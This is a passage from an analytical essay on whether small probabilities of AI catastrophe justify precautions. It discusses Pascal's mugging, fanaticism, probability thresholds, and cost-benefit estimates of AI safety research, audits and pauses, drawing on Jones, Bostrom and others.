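A milder version of the same response uses statistics. Suppose the effects of charitable projects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates one project's effect at X, with a standard error that is also X. Combining the bell curve with the estimate gives a best estimate of X/(1 + X²). This is 0.4 if X is 2, but only about 0.001 if X is 1,000, so the wilder claim deserves less money. The weakness is the assumption of a bell curve, under which an effect of 1,000 practically never happens. Eradicating smallpox probably did far more good than any bell curve fitted to ordinary charities would allow.

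### Ignoring small probabilities

In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a simpler rule, which goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. The rule is to treat very small probabilities as zero and then calculate expected values as usual. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* says this is attractive because it avoids the absurd results and keeps a simple way of weighing probability against value.

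Taken literally, the rule fails. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game like the following. A computer picks a whole number at random from −1 to ten million, and the player receives that many dollars. Everyone should play, since only one number loses money, and the loss is a dollar. But if the threshold is one in a million, every outcome falls below it, so the rule leaves the player no outcomes to consider.

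In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) revise the rule so that it ranks outcomes from worst to best and disregards only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. This handles Pruss's game, because it removes only a few very high and very low numbers. But they point out that the revised rule still counts creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just under the threshold as no better than creating a single life with a probability just over it.

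The cliff matters for catastrophes too. Suppose a government ignores any risk below one in a million and otherwise values each life at $10 million, the figure used earlier. It would pay up to about $89 billion to remove a 1 in 900,000 chance that everyone dies, and nothing to remove a 1 in 1.1 million chance. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude a possibility stop caring how bad it is. This government would pay nothing to remove the smaller risk whether it threatened everyone or a single village.

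Other repairs may be possible, but Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that anyone who adopts a rule of ignoring small probabilities needs a way to decide which ones to ignore, and that some ways of deciding leave them vulnerable to Pascal's mugging again.

### Putting a limit on value

Pascal could also hold that there is a limit to how good anything can be. If no number of happy days is worth more to him than a trillion (10¹²), then an offer with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of success is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a happy day, so he keeps his wallet.

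Beckstead and Thomas use a choice between two coin tosses to illustrate a consequence of putting an upper limit on value. In the first, heads brings ten billion years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If the value of ten billion happy years is already very close to the limit, the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra happy years, so the first toss is better, though few people would choose it.

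A limit on the value of the whole world has even stranger results. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world's value might already be near the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly increase it. Even with a limit, very unlikely possibilities can still determine what we should do. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historical records show that the past was equally happy, though historians can't quite rule out forgery. The inhabitants can choose an option that modestly helps everyone alive if the records are true, or one that helps just a few people if they are false. If the records are true, the world is so near its limit that helping everyone adds almost nothing. The inhabitants may therefore have to choose the second option, even though forgery is very unlikely.

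AI risk is about losses, and a limit on how bad things can get is harder to accept than a limit on how good they can get. As Beckstead and Thomas say, further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad because there have been many already. Someone who thinks they do become less bad could refuse to exchange a 10% chance of a gigantic disaster for a 10.01% chance of a far smaller one.

### Accepting the conclusion

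Some philosophers would rather accept that a tiny chance of something good enough outweighs any modest certainty. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, gives the name "fanaticism" to the view that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any value v, there is some larger value V such that

V with probability ε is better than v for certain.

His main example is a choice between two charities to receive $2,000. One would certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Under fanaticism, funding the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

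Wilkinson admits that he finds this very counterintuitive. But he thinks people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. For example, rejecting it can make the right choice today depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he defends that argument against two critics.

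Fanatics have trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who holds one ticket and learns what another paid would therefore prefer her own unopened ticket to that prize, whatever the amount, even though the two tickets were equally good before either draw. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a version of this problem arises for anyone who accepts fanaticism, even without expected-value theory. They also show that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good.

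This makes fanaticism a poor basis for supporting AI safety. A fanatic who supports it because the stakes are enormous would have to abandon it for anything with a slim chance of infinite value. A reader of *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* argues that if there is a slim chance that everybody goes to heaven, a consistent fanatic ought to want humanity to end painlessly as soon as possible.

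### Why no theory escapes

Beckstead and Thomas show that no theory can avoid all these problems. In their example, a dying man has a ticket that will certainly give him one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. The man accepts, and the devil offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each exchange multiplies the payoff by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like an excellent trade. After 50,000 exchanges, the man has a ticket with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of giving him 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and he dies that night.

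There are only three ways to evaluate these deals. On a "reckless" theory, the final ticket is better than the first, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. On a "timid" theory, at some point no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight loss of probability. The third option is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

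Beckstead and Thomas use a smaller example to argue against timidity, which may seem like the natural choice. A machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer modifies it so that, when it works, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. That is clearly an improvement. She then improves it again by raising the larger number to 100,000 and lowering the smaller one to 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginably large number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every step was an improvement, the final machine must be better than the original, but a timid theory can imply that it isn't.

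Skeptics can't discredit expected-value reasoning just by pointing to Pascal's mugging, because every alternative also has bad results. Defenders of the basic argument still have to consider how small the probability is, even when the stakes are enormous, because ignoring it requires a theory with problems at least as serious. The theories disagree mainly about extreme cases far from ordinary life. They mostly agree about a 1% chance of losing eight billion lives, so a person can take that risk seriously without choosing among them.

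### Paying everyone who asks

The programmer Bram Cohen offers a more practical reason to refuse. In his version, a man says he is a stranded alien who needs $20 to repair his ship, after which he will bring back "$1 bazillion" worth of resources and create a utopia. Cohen argues that if everyone on a planet paid, con artists would learn to claim they were aliens and would eventually take nearly everything the planet produced. He would tell the man that he is willing in principle to help any stranded alien but wants some evidence first, because money he gives to a con artist can't go to a real alien later.

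The last point is the strongest part of the reply. If a ruined economy were the only drawback of paying, the mugger could outweigh it by promising something more valuable. But wasting the money also reduces the chance of helping a genuine alien, so an equally enormous value counts against paying. A policy of asking for evidence also discourages the false claims that a policy of paying would encourage.

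Cohen applies this to people who say that AI will inevitably destroy humanity and that any work on AI only brings the end closer. He considers both claims speculative, and finds it just as plausible that AI will bring utopia or that safety research could delay disaster for centuries. He complains that institutes that study AI safety without building AI have achieved almost nothing, and he prefers researchers who build AI with a strong focus on safety.

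His rule is a good one. It tells us to ignore claims that a liar could make just as easily as an honest person, not to ignore low probabilities. Some warnings about AI are claims of this kind, and so are some companies' promises. The rule doesn't exclude test results that outsiders can check, even if those results leave the size of the danger uncertain. The people he criticizes also hold a stronger view than Chappell, who doesn't say that disaster is inevitable.

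### Where a threshold could lie

Few writers have tried to say how small a probability must be to count as Pascalian, according to *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* (2025). In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis (2023) proposes that nobody should use the mugging objection against a risk of one in a million or more. He thinks one in ten billion could reasonably count as Pascalian, but one in a hundred certainly couldn't. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* warns against using this objection to dismiss anything above about one in 10,000, though it rejects ignoring any probability just because it is small. The post adds that Russian roulette would still be unacceptable if the gun had more than ten chambers.

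Lewis supports his figure with precautions people already take. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Pilots still practise for it in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. A pilot who skipped the training would probably never need it, but nobody thinks that pilots who train are falling for Pascal's mugging.

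Lewis also sees a difficulty with any fixed probability threshold. By his rough estimate, crossing a road without looking carries about an eight in a million chance of serious injury. Somebody who ignored every risk below one in 100,000 would therefore never look. But if she crossed one road a day for sixty years, her total chance of serious injury would be about 16%, far above the threshold. Lewis therefore suggests asking whether a risk reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

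Vasco Grilo estimates the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, a tenth of Lewis's threshold. But if the risk stayed constant, it would reach the threshold of one in a million over a century. A dinosaur-killing asteroid is about as unlikely, and Lewis thinks most people are glad that astronomers look for them. So even Grilo's figure is too high to dismiss automatically, though it might justify only a modest effort.

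Price prefers a threshold that varies with the stakes, under the slogan "big bang, low bar". The worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. For AI that could destroy humanity, he starts from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He offers this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the risk we should accept.

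Price doesn't say what corresponds to a flight in the comparison. If it is the release of a new AI model, and companies release a hundred models a year, then a limit of one in 10 million per release allows a total risk of about one in 10,000 over a decade. If it is the whole development of AI, the total risk allowed is one in 10 million, which is a thousand times lower.

Price doesn't say how quickly the bar should fall as the stakes rise. An airliner crash might kill 150 people, and human extinction would kill about 50 million times as many. If the bar fell in proportion, the acceptable risk of extinction would be about two in a quadrillion. Nobody could show that any new technology is that safe, and a mugger could lower the bar further by naming more victims. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable, but answers that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise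 the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

Official estimates of small probabilities also deserve suspicion. Price recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the *Challenger* disaster put the risk at about 1 in 100.

Chappell's 1% chance that ASI arrives within five years is 10,000 times Lewis's threshold. A 0.1% chance of disaster would still be a thousand times the threshold. So someone who accepts numbers anywhere near these can't dismiss the basic argument as a mugging. The charge is fair against someone who says the stakes would justify action even if the chance were one in a trillion. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) invents a mugger who argues this way to try to get a pint of beer out of a descendant of Pascal. He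 appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than claiming magic powers.

Many skeptics who use the phrase "Pascal's mugging" are objecting that the 1% estimate has no good evidence behind it, not that it is too small to act on. That objection is serious, but it would be just as serious if the estimate were 40%.

### The chance of making a difference

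The discussion so far has been about the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, known in slang as "p(doom)". In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) argues that what matters instead is the probability that a particular action will prevent the catastrophe.

Thornley imagines that at the end of time God will toss a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is high, at 50%, but the stranger is almost certainly lying. Handing over the wallet therefore has almost no chance of changing anything, and the offer is still a Pascal's mugging. Similarly, a person who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone might have only a negligible chance of preventing it.

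Defenders of AI safety work have tried to estimate that chance. One calculation supposes a 10% chance that humanity creates superintelligence within a century, and a 30% chance that harder and earlier work could make it safe. A team of five who spend their careers on the problem might add 1% of that 30%. The team's chance of making the difference is then

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0003

or 0.03%, which is about one in 17,000 for each member. That is well above Lewis's threshold. But the last factor is a guess, and a skeptic who replaced the 1% with a thousandth of 1% would get one in 17 million. People in the field also disagree about which projects reduce the danger and which increase it, so one has to subtract the chance of making things worse.

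Thornley thinks that an individual's chance of making a difference is high enough, partly because a chain of at most about four acquaintances connects any reader to presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, because similar chains connect those people to everyone who wants the opposite.

Voting provides a better argument against requiring one person's action to have a large effect. According to Lewis, the chance that one vote decides an election with N voters is between 1/N and 10/N. Suppose the chance is one in two million in a country of 20 million voters, and that the better party would benefit each of them by $200. The vote is worth a hundredth of a cent to the person who casts it, but $2,000 to the voters as a whole. If it's reasonable to vote for their sake, a chance below one in a million can be worth acting on.

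A reader of Thornley's post makes the related point that small contributions can add up. Suppose that 10,000 people could together lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, or one in a million each on average. If each of them declined because that was too small to matter, they would forgo a reduction that would save 80 million lives in expectation. It is unclear whether 10,000 researchers could achieve this. We know how votes add up to a result, but nobody knows how much each additional researcher reduces the risk, and the last thousand may contribute much less than the first.

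Another reader replied to Thornley that people usually argue about what society should do, not about what one person should do with a career. Thornley agreed that this matters, because we can much more safely assume that the world or the American government could avert a likely disaster than that a given individual could. Chappell's conclusion is about what people in general should do, so the tiny share of any one individual is not an objection to it. But the assumption that society could avert the disaster still needs support, and fergusq rejects it when he says that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% and a public program would cut it by a tenth, the program has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing the disaster, which is above any plausible threshold for ignoring small probabilities. If the program would cut the risk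 by only a millionth, the chance is one in a billion, and the size of the original risk does little to justify the program.

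## How much insurance the expected value supports, and what it costs

Once we have a probability of disaster and an estimate of how far a program would reduce it, we can work out what the program is worth. A precaution pays if

c < p × r × L

where c is its cost, p is the probability of the harm without it, r is the fraction of that probability it removes, and L is the size of the loss. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, at which the expected benefit just equals the cost:

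p* = c / (r × L)

The $30 smoke alarm in the earlier example halves the chance of a $10 million loss, so its break-even probability is 30 / (0.5 × 10,000,000), or six in a million. The household's risk was 1 in 10,000, about 17 times higher. Even if the household had overestimated the danger tenfold, the alarm would still have been worth buying. The formula is therefore useful to people who disagree about p, because they may still agree on whether p is above or below p*.

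Because p, r and L are multiplied together, a tenfold overestimate of r inflates the product as much as a tenfold overestimate of p, but people argue far more about p. The term c includes money and any other danger that the precaution makes worse. If a precaution delays a cure for a disease, for example, c includes the deaths caused by the delay.

### Where the comparison with insurance fails

Calling AI precautions "cheap insurance" is a loose comparison. Fire insurance pays the owner after a house burns down, but it doesn't make a fire less likely. Insurers base the price on how often similar houses burn, and nobody has such figures for ASI. After human extinction there would be nobody to pay a claim or collect one, so a precaution against extinction is worthless unless it lowers the risk.

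Somebody who insures her house knows roughly what she will get if it burns, because the amount is in the contract, but somebody who pays for AI safety research doesn't know whether it will work. The homeowner can also learn something about the size of the risk from her premium, because an insurer loses money if it often underestimates risk. Funders of AI safety research can't do the same, because there is no market price for preventing an AI disaster.

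People also have a good reason to pay more for insurance than the loss they expect. A fire policy costs more than its average payout because the company has expenses and wants a profit, but it pays out when the owner has just lost her home and a dollar is worth more to her. That reason doesn't apply to precautions. If a precaution fails and people survive the catastrophe, they have suffered the loss and are also poorer by the price of the precaution. Anyone who thinks we should pay extra because a catastrophe would be so terrible should use a higher value for L.

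The smoke alarm is a better comparison, since it does lower the risk of death.

### Jones's estimate for the United States

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) puts numbers into a calculation of this kind. He begins with Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. Americans responded by sharply limiting their economic activity, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large as the risk from Covid-19, so he suggests that a comparable effort could be worthwhile.

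Jones admits that the analogy has many limitations. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% is also the death rate after people had taken precautions, so we know c for Covid but not r, because we can't tell how many deaths the lost income prevented.

His next argument uses the value that American agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million, which means that people will pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes sometime in the next two decades, people could spread the payment over those years, at roughly 5% of GDP a year. That figure is a ceiling, because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk.

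This way of valuing risk becomes less reliable as the risk grows. At the same rate, a person would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk, which few people have. Jones's formal model accounts for this because each dollar a person gives up reduces their well-being more than the one before.

The model describes a typical person who divides her income between consumption and lowering the risk. The danger comes once, at the end of a period that Jones sets at ten years. If she spends x, the probability of extinction is

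δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model's decision-maker cares only about her own life, so the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

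With those figures, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. If the risk is 1% but spending can remove only a fifth of it, the best share is 5.9%.

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The risk could be anything from zero to 2%, for example, and the share of it that spending could remove could be anything from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

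These results are hard to reconcile with the rule that c must be less than p × r × L. In the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, so the spending fails the rule. Yet 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to more than a year and a half of GDP.

The discrepancy seems to come from the units. The model measures spending in decades of income but the value of a life in years of income, which overstates the value of a life tenfold. With both in the same units, the best share to spend in the baseline is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, the best share would also be zero in more than three-quarters of the simulations. Jones labels the paper version 0.5, so he may revise it.

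Jones's simpler argument, that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, doesn't have this problem. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. Against a 1% risk, that would be worth the money if it removed at least 8.5% of the risk (0.085 × $100,000 = $8,500). In his baseline it removes only about 3.3%. But he cites no data on how effective such spending would be, and someone who thinks it would remove 10% of the risk can still support it.

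Counting future generations also strengthens the case for spending. In one variation, Jones gives them twice the weight of the people alive now, which triples L. The program would then have to remove only 2.8% of the risk, a threshold that even his baseline meets. So people who agree that the risk is 1% can still disagree about spending on this scale, depending on how much of the risk they think the money can remove and whose lives they count.

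### The same sum for a skeptic

Suppose that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million, as Vasco Grilo estimates, and that a precaution would halve it. At $10 million a life, the precaution is worth

10⁻⁷ × 0.5 × $10,000,000 = $0.50

per person. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $170 million, or $17 million a year for ten years. If every country used the American value for a life, the world's total would be about $4 billion, though governments in poorer countries generally use lower values.

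For somebody who puts the risk at 0.1%, halving it is worth $5,000 per person, or $1.7 trillion for the United States. That is ten thousand times Grilo's figure, because 0.1% is ten thousand times the risk Grilo assumes.

Under the rule, Grilo therefore can't dismiss the danger entirely, and he doesn't try to. But $170 million is the most that Americans should pay to halve a risk of one in ten million, and halving it might cost more. If the best available program would remove only a thousandth of the risk, it is worth $340,000, which might pay one or two researchers for a year.

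Even with his original units, Jones finds that nothing is worth spending at a much higher risk of 0.1% if the rest of the baseline stays the same. Under his assumptions, $300 billion would remove only about a third of 1% of the danger, so no small program could come close to halving it.

### How much of the risk can anyone remove?

The commenter fergusq says that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, which implies that r is close to zero. If he is right, safety research is a waste of money however large p and L are.

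In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) partly agrees. Until AGI exists, researchers can study weaker systems, develop theories, and devise methods that seem likely to work on stronger ones. But they don't know which algorithms will matter, which limits what they can test. Bostrom expects moderate progress in this phase. Once developers have a system capable of AGI, researchers could run it under controlled conditions, look for failures, and use it to help with their research. He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

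These are assumptions that Bostrom makes for a model, and he has no measurements to support them. They suggest that a year of research will do more good later than it does now, but not that research now does none. If the most productive phase lasts only a few weeks or months, it will be too short to train people from scratch. Somebody has to have trained them, and built the testing equipment, beforehand. (Whether to save most of the money until then is a question about the value of waiting.)

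Using fergusq's objection against near-term precautions has a further problem. He thinks present methods won't lead to ASI. If he is right, research on present systems may well teach us little about ASI, but ASI is also unlikely to arrive within the decade. If ASI does arrive that soon, present methods will probably have produced it, and research on them will have been relevant. The formula should use the value of r in the cases where disaster would otherwise happen, which can be reasonably high even for someone who thinks those cases are improbable.

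fergusq's other objection is that the field is no longer neglected. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest solutions, so each additional million dollars tends to do less than the one before. But the field was still small in 2024. According to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 article from The New York Times, the software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated that the world spent a little over $100 million that year on reducing the existential risk from AI. That is about 0.03% of what Jones thinks the United States alone could justify. McAleese worked from databases of grants, though, so he probably missed much of what AI companies spend on making their own systems safe.

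AI companies will probably take some precautions unprompted, but probably not enough. A company counts its own losses, which can't exceed what it is worth. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, 3,400 times the value of a trillion-dollar company. Paying for a precaution can therefore be a bad deal for a company even when the precaution is well worth its cost to the country.

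Competition makes this worse. Gilson quotes Jones, who compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Each company reasons that the others will keep racing whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are, so it should race too. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, to pay for safety research.

The field may soon have much more money than it had in 2024. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) warns of a possible "funding shock" and asks how much new money the field could use well. He cites an estimate that philanthropists could spend between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in total. Just 1% of the lower figure would give AI safety $370 million a year, more than three times McAleese's estimate for 2024. Someone who thought r was high for the first $100 million could reasonably expect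 the next $270 million to add much less.

Nobody has measured r, but we can calculate how high it must be for research to be worth its cost. At a 1% risk, the expected loss to Americans is $34 trillion, so $100 million of research is worthwhile if it removes 3 millionths of the risk. At a 0.1% risk, it must remove 30 millionths. Both thresholds are very low, and a year's work by the whole field might well meet them.

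But if the research removes only three millionths of a 1% risk, it has about a 1 in 34 million chance of preventing the disaster. Lewis thinks nobody should use the mugging objection when the chance is one in a million or higher, and this chance is far lower. Someone who treats his figure as a minimum would need the research to remove at least 1 in 10,000 of the risk. That is still a modest amount for a whole field, but the size of the stakes isn't evidence that researchers can achieve it, so that needs a separate argument.

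r can also be negative, if research makes AI more useful and so hastens the danger by more than it reduces it.

### From research to a halt

Precautions differ enormously in cost. The table gives the break-even probability for five of them, assuming each would remove a tenth of the risk. It counts only American lives, at $10 million each, and covers ten years. The research cost is McAleese's estimate for 2024, continued for a decade. The other costs are invented for illustration.

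| Measure | Cost over ten years | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Research at the 2024 level | $1 billion | 1 in 340,000 |
| Safety tests and public reports | $10 billion | 1 in 34,000 |
| Outside audits | $30 billion | 1 in 11,000 |
| A one-year pause by the whole industry | $3.1 trillion | 1 in 110 |
| An indefinite halt (first ten years only) | $17 trillion | 1 in 20 |

The last two costs assume that AI would otherwise add one percentage point a year to economic growth. With a one-year pause, output is about 1% lower in each of the ten years than it would have been. With a halt, the gap widens by a point every year and reaches 10% at the end of the decade.

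Research restricts nobody, though it uses money and talented people that could have gone to something else. Tests and reports take staff time and can delay a product. Developers already have to do some testing to find out whether a system works, so only the additional tests count as an added burden. DT Next says the world is putting trillions of dollars into speeding up AI, and $1 billion a year is very little in comparison. Testing may be harder on small companies, which have to run much the same tests as large ones.

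Audits are more burdensome because outsiders need access to the systems and to the staff who understand them, and companies worry about what competitors might learn. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing evidence from METR's report. Audits add little delay if the auditor can only publish findings, but an auditor who can block a release can impose a pause, which adds to the burden of the audit.

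OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work in 2026. A company that does this bears most of the loss itself, because its equipment sits idle and its competitors get ahead. The public loses little because other companies keep working, but it may also gain little if the danger comes from one of those companies. A pause by the whole industry avoids that problem but delays any benefits of the technology for everyone.

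The break-even probability is a hundred times as high for an industry-wide pause as for outside audits. Even if audits cost ten times as much as the table assumes, they would break even at about 1 in 1,100. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 should therefore support the first three measures and reject the last two. Research, tests and audits take money and staff time. An industry-wide pause is much more expensive because people begin to give up the technology itself.

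A halt might remove far more than a tenth of the risk, perhaps nearly all of it while the halt lasted. On that assumption, it would break even at a risk of 1 in 200 over the first decade. But a ten-year halt might only postpone the danger, and the cost of a permanent one would keep growing every year.

### What a halt would give up

AI may raise growth by much more than the assumed one percentage point. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI could raise growth to 10% a year and asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return.

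In the simpler of his two models, each year of using AI carries a 1% chance of ending the world. Society should go on using it as long as

v × δ < g

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. The left side is then 6%, which is less than 10%, so people should go ahead. As they get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth. v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

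How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. In that case, people should continue for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a total risk of 33%. (Real GDP per person in the United States only doubled in the past 40 years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.) With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which makes extra consumption lose its value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, they should stop at a total risk of 2%.

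A small change in the yearly risk can overturn these results. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side of the rule is already 12%, and people should never start. Jones calls both figures "completely made up".

In his second model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt AI, and AI may also help them live longer. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. (The last two columns use a coefficient of 1.01 in the first row.)

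| Risk aversion | 1% risk for each year of use | Single risk, faster growth | Single risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life raises the acceptable risk so much because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. With a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Halving the yearly death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, so people would be risking their lives in exchange for more years of life.

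The second model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so it leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and their limits would be lower.

These limits apply to P(C | A), the chance of catastrophe if ASI arrives, rather than to the overall chance of catastrophe. If nobody is going to build ASI, a ban prevents no disaster and gives up no benefits, so the chance of arrival changes the expected benefit and the expected loss from a ban in the same proportion. Someone who gives ASI a 1% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of disaster if it does should compare the 10% with the table. Ten percent is above the 4.9% limit but well below 29%, so her view of a ban may depend on whether she expects ASI to cure diseases.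 A ban on all AI development would be harder to justify, because it would also give up the much more certain benefits of weaker systems.

None of this justifies skipping the cheaper measures, because even a person who would accept a 25% risk of death to double her lifespan would prefer a 20% risk for the same gain.

Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and first asks what would maximize their life expectancy. They have about 40 years left on average. If ASI gave everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Where x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy if

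(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If ASI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The arithmetic is correct, but life expectancy is a poor guide to gambles this extreme. As Bostrom notes, few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. His later models account for this and for people caring more about the near future. He leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, still reads the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent".

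In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then delay deployment for some months or a few years, while safety research is most productive. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when pausing would help. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or to the military. Chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. Any of these would lower r, and some could make it negative.

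We can use his figures to estimate how much a pause has to achieve. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is nearly 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose, very optimistically, that ASI would prevent all these deaths as soon as developers released it. A pause would then save more lives than are lost during the delay only if each year lowered the chance of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. If the chance is 10% when AGI is ready, a three-month pause has to remove about a fiftieth of it, and a ten-year pause has to remove nearly four-fifths. If ASI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, these requirements also fall to a tenth.

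## What precautionary principles require

Calculations of this kind need a probability of catastrophe, and many people doubt that anyone can supply one. Precautionary principles are rules for such cases, where governments have to decide how to treat a possible danger while scientists still disagree about whether it is real. The idea goes back at least to German environmental laws of the 1970s, as Sandin, Peterson and colleagues note in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (2002), and it now appears in treaties on the climate, chemicals and biotechnology. If such a principle is sound and covers AI, defenders of the basic argument might not need to defend the 1% figure.

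### From Rio to Wingspread

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

The 1998 Wingspread Statement came from a meeting in Wisconsin held by the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American advocacy group. It states that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established how the activity causes the harm.

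The Rio version covers only serious or irreversible damage and only cost-effective measures, while the Wingspread version has neither limit. Sandin and colleagues call the Rio version "argumentative", because it rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay without requiring anyone to act, and the Wingspread version "prescriptive", because it calls for action. For example, a government could leave a suspected pollutant alone because no available measure worked and still comply with the Rio Declaration.

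*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) classes the Wingspread Statement among the strict versions, under which the mere possibility of severe damage justifies measures, usually bans, at any cost. This reading is harsher than the statement's wording. *Defending the precautionary principle against three criticisms* (Ahteensuu, 2007) points out that the statement also requires people to examine the alternatives, including doing nothing.

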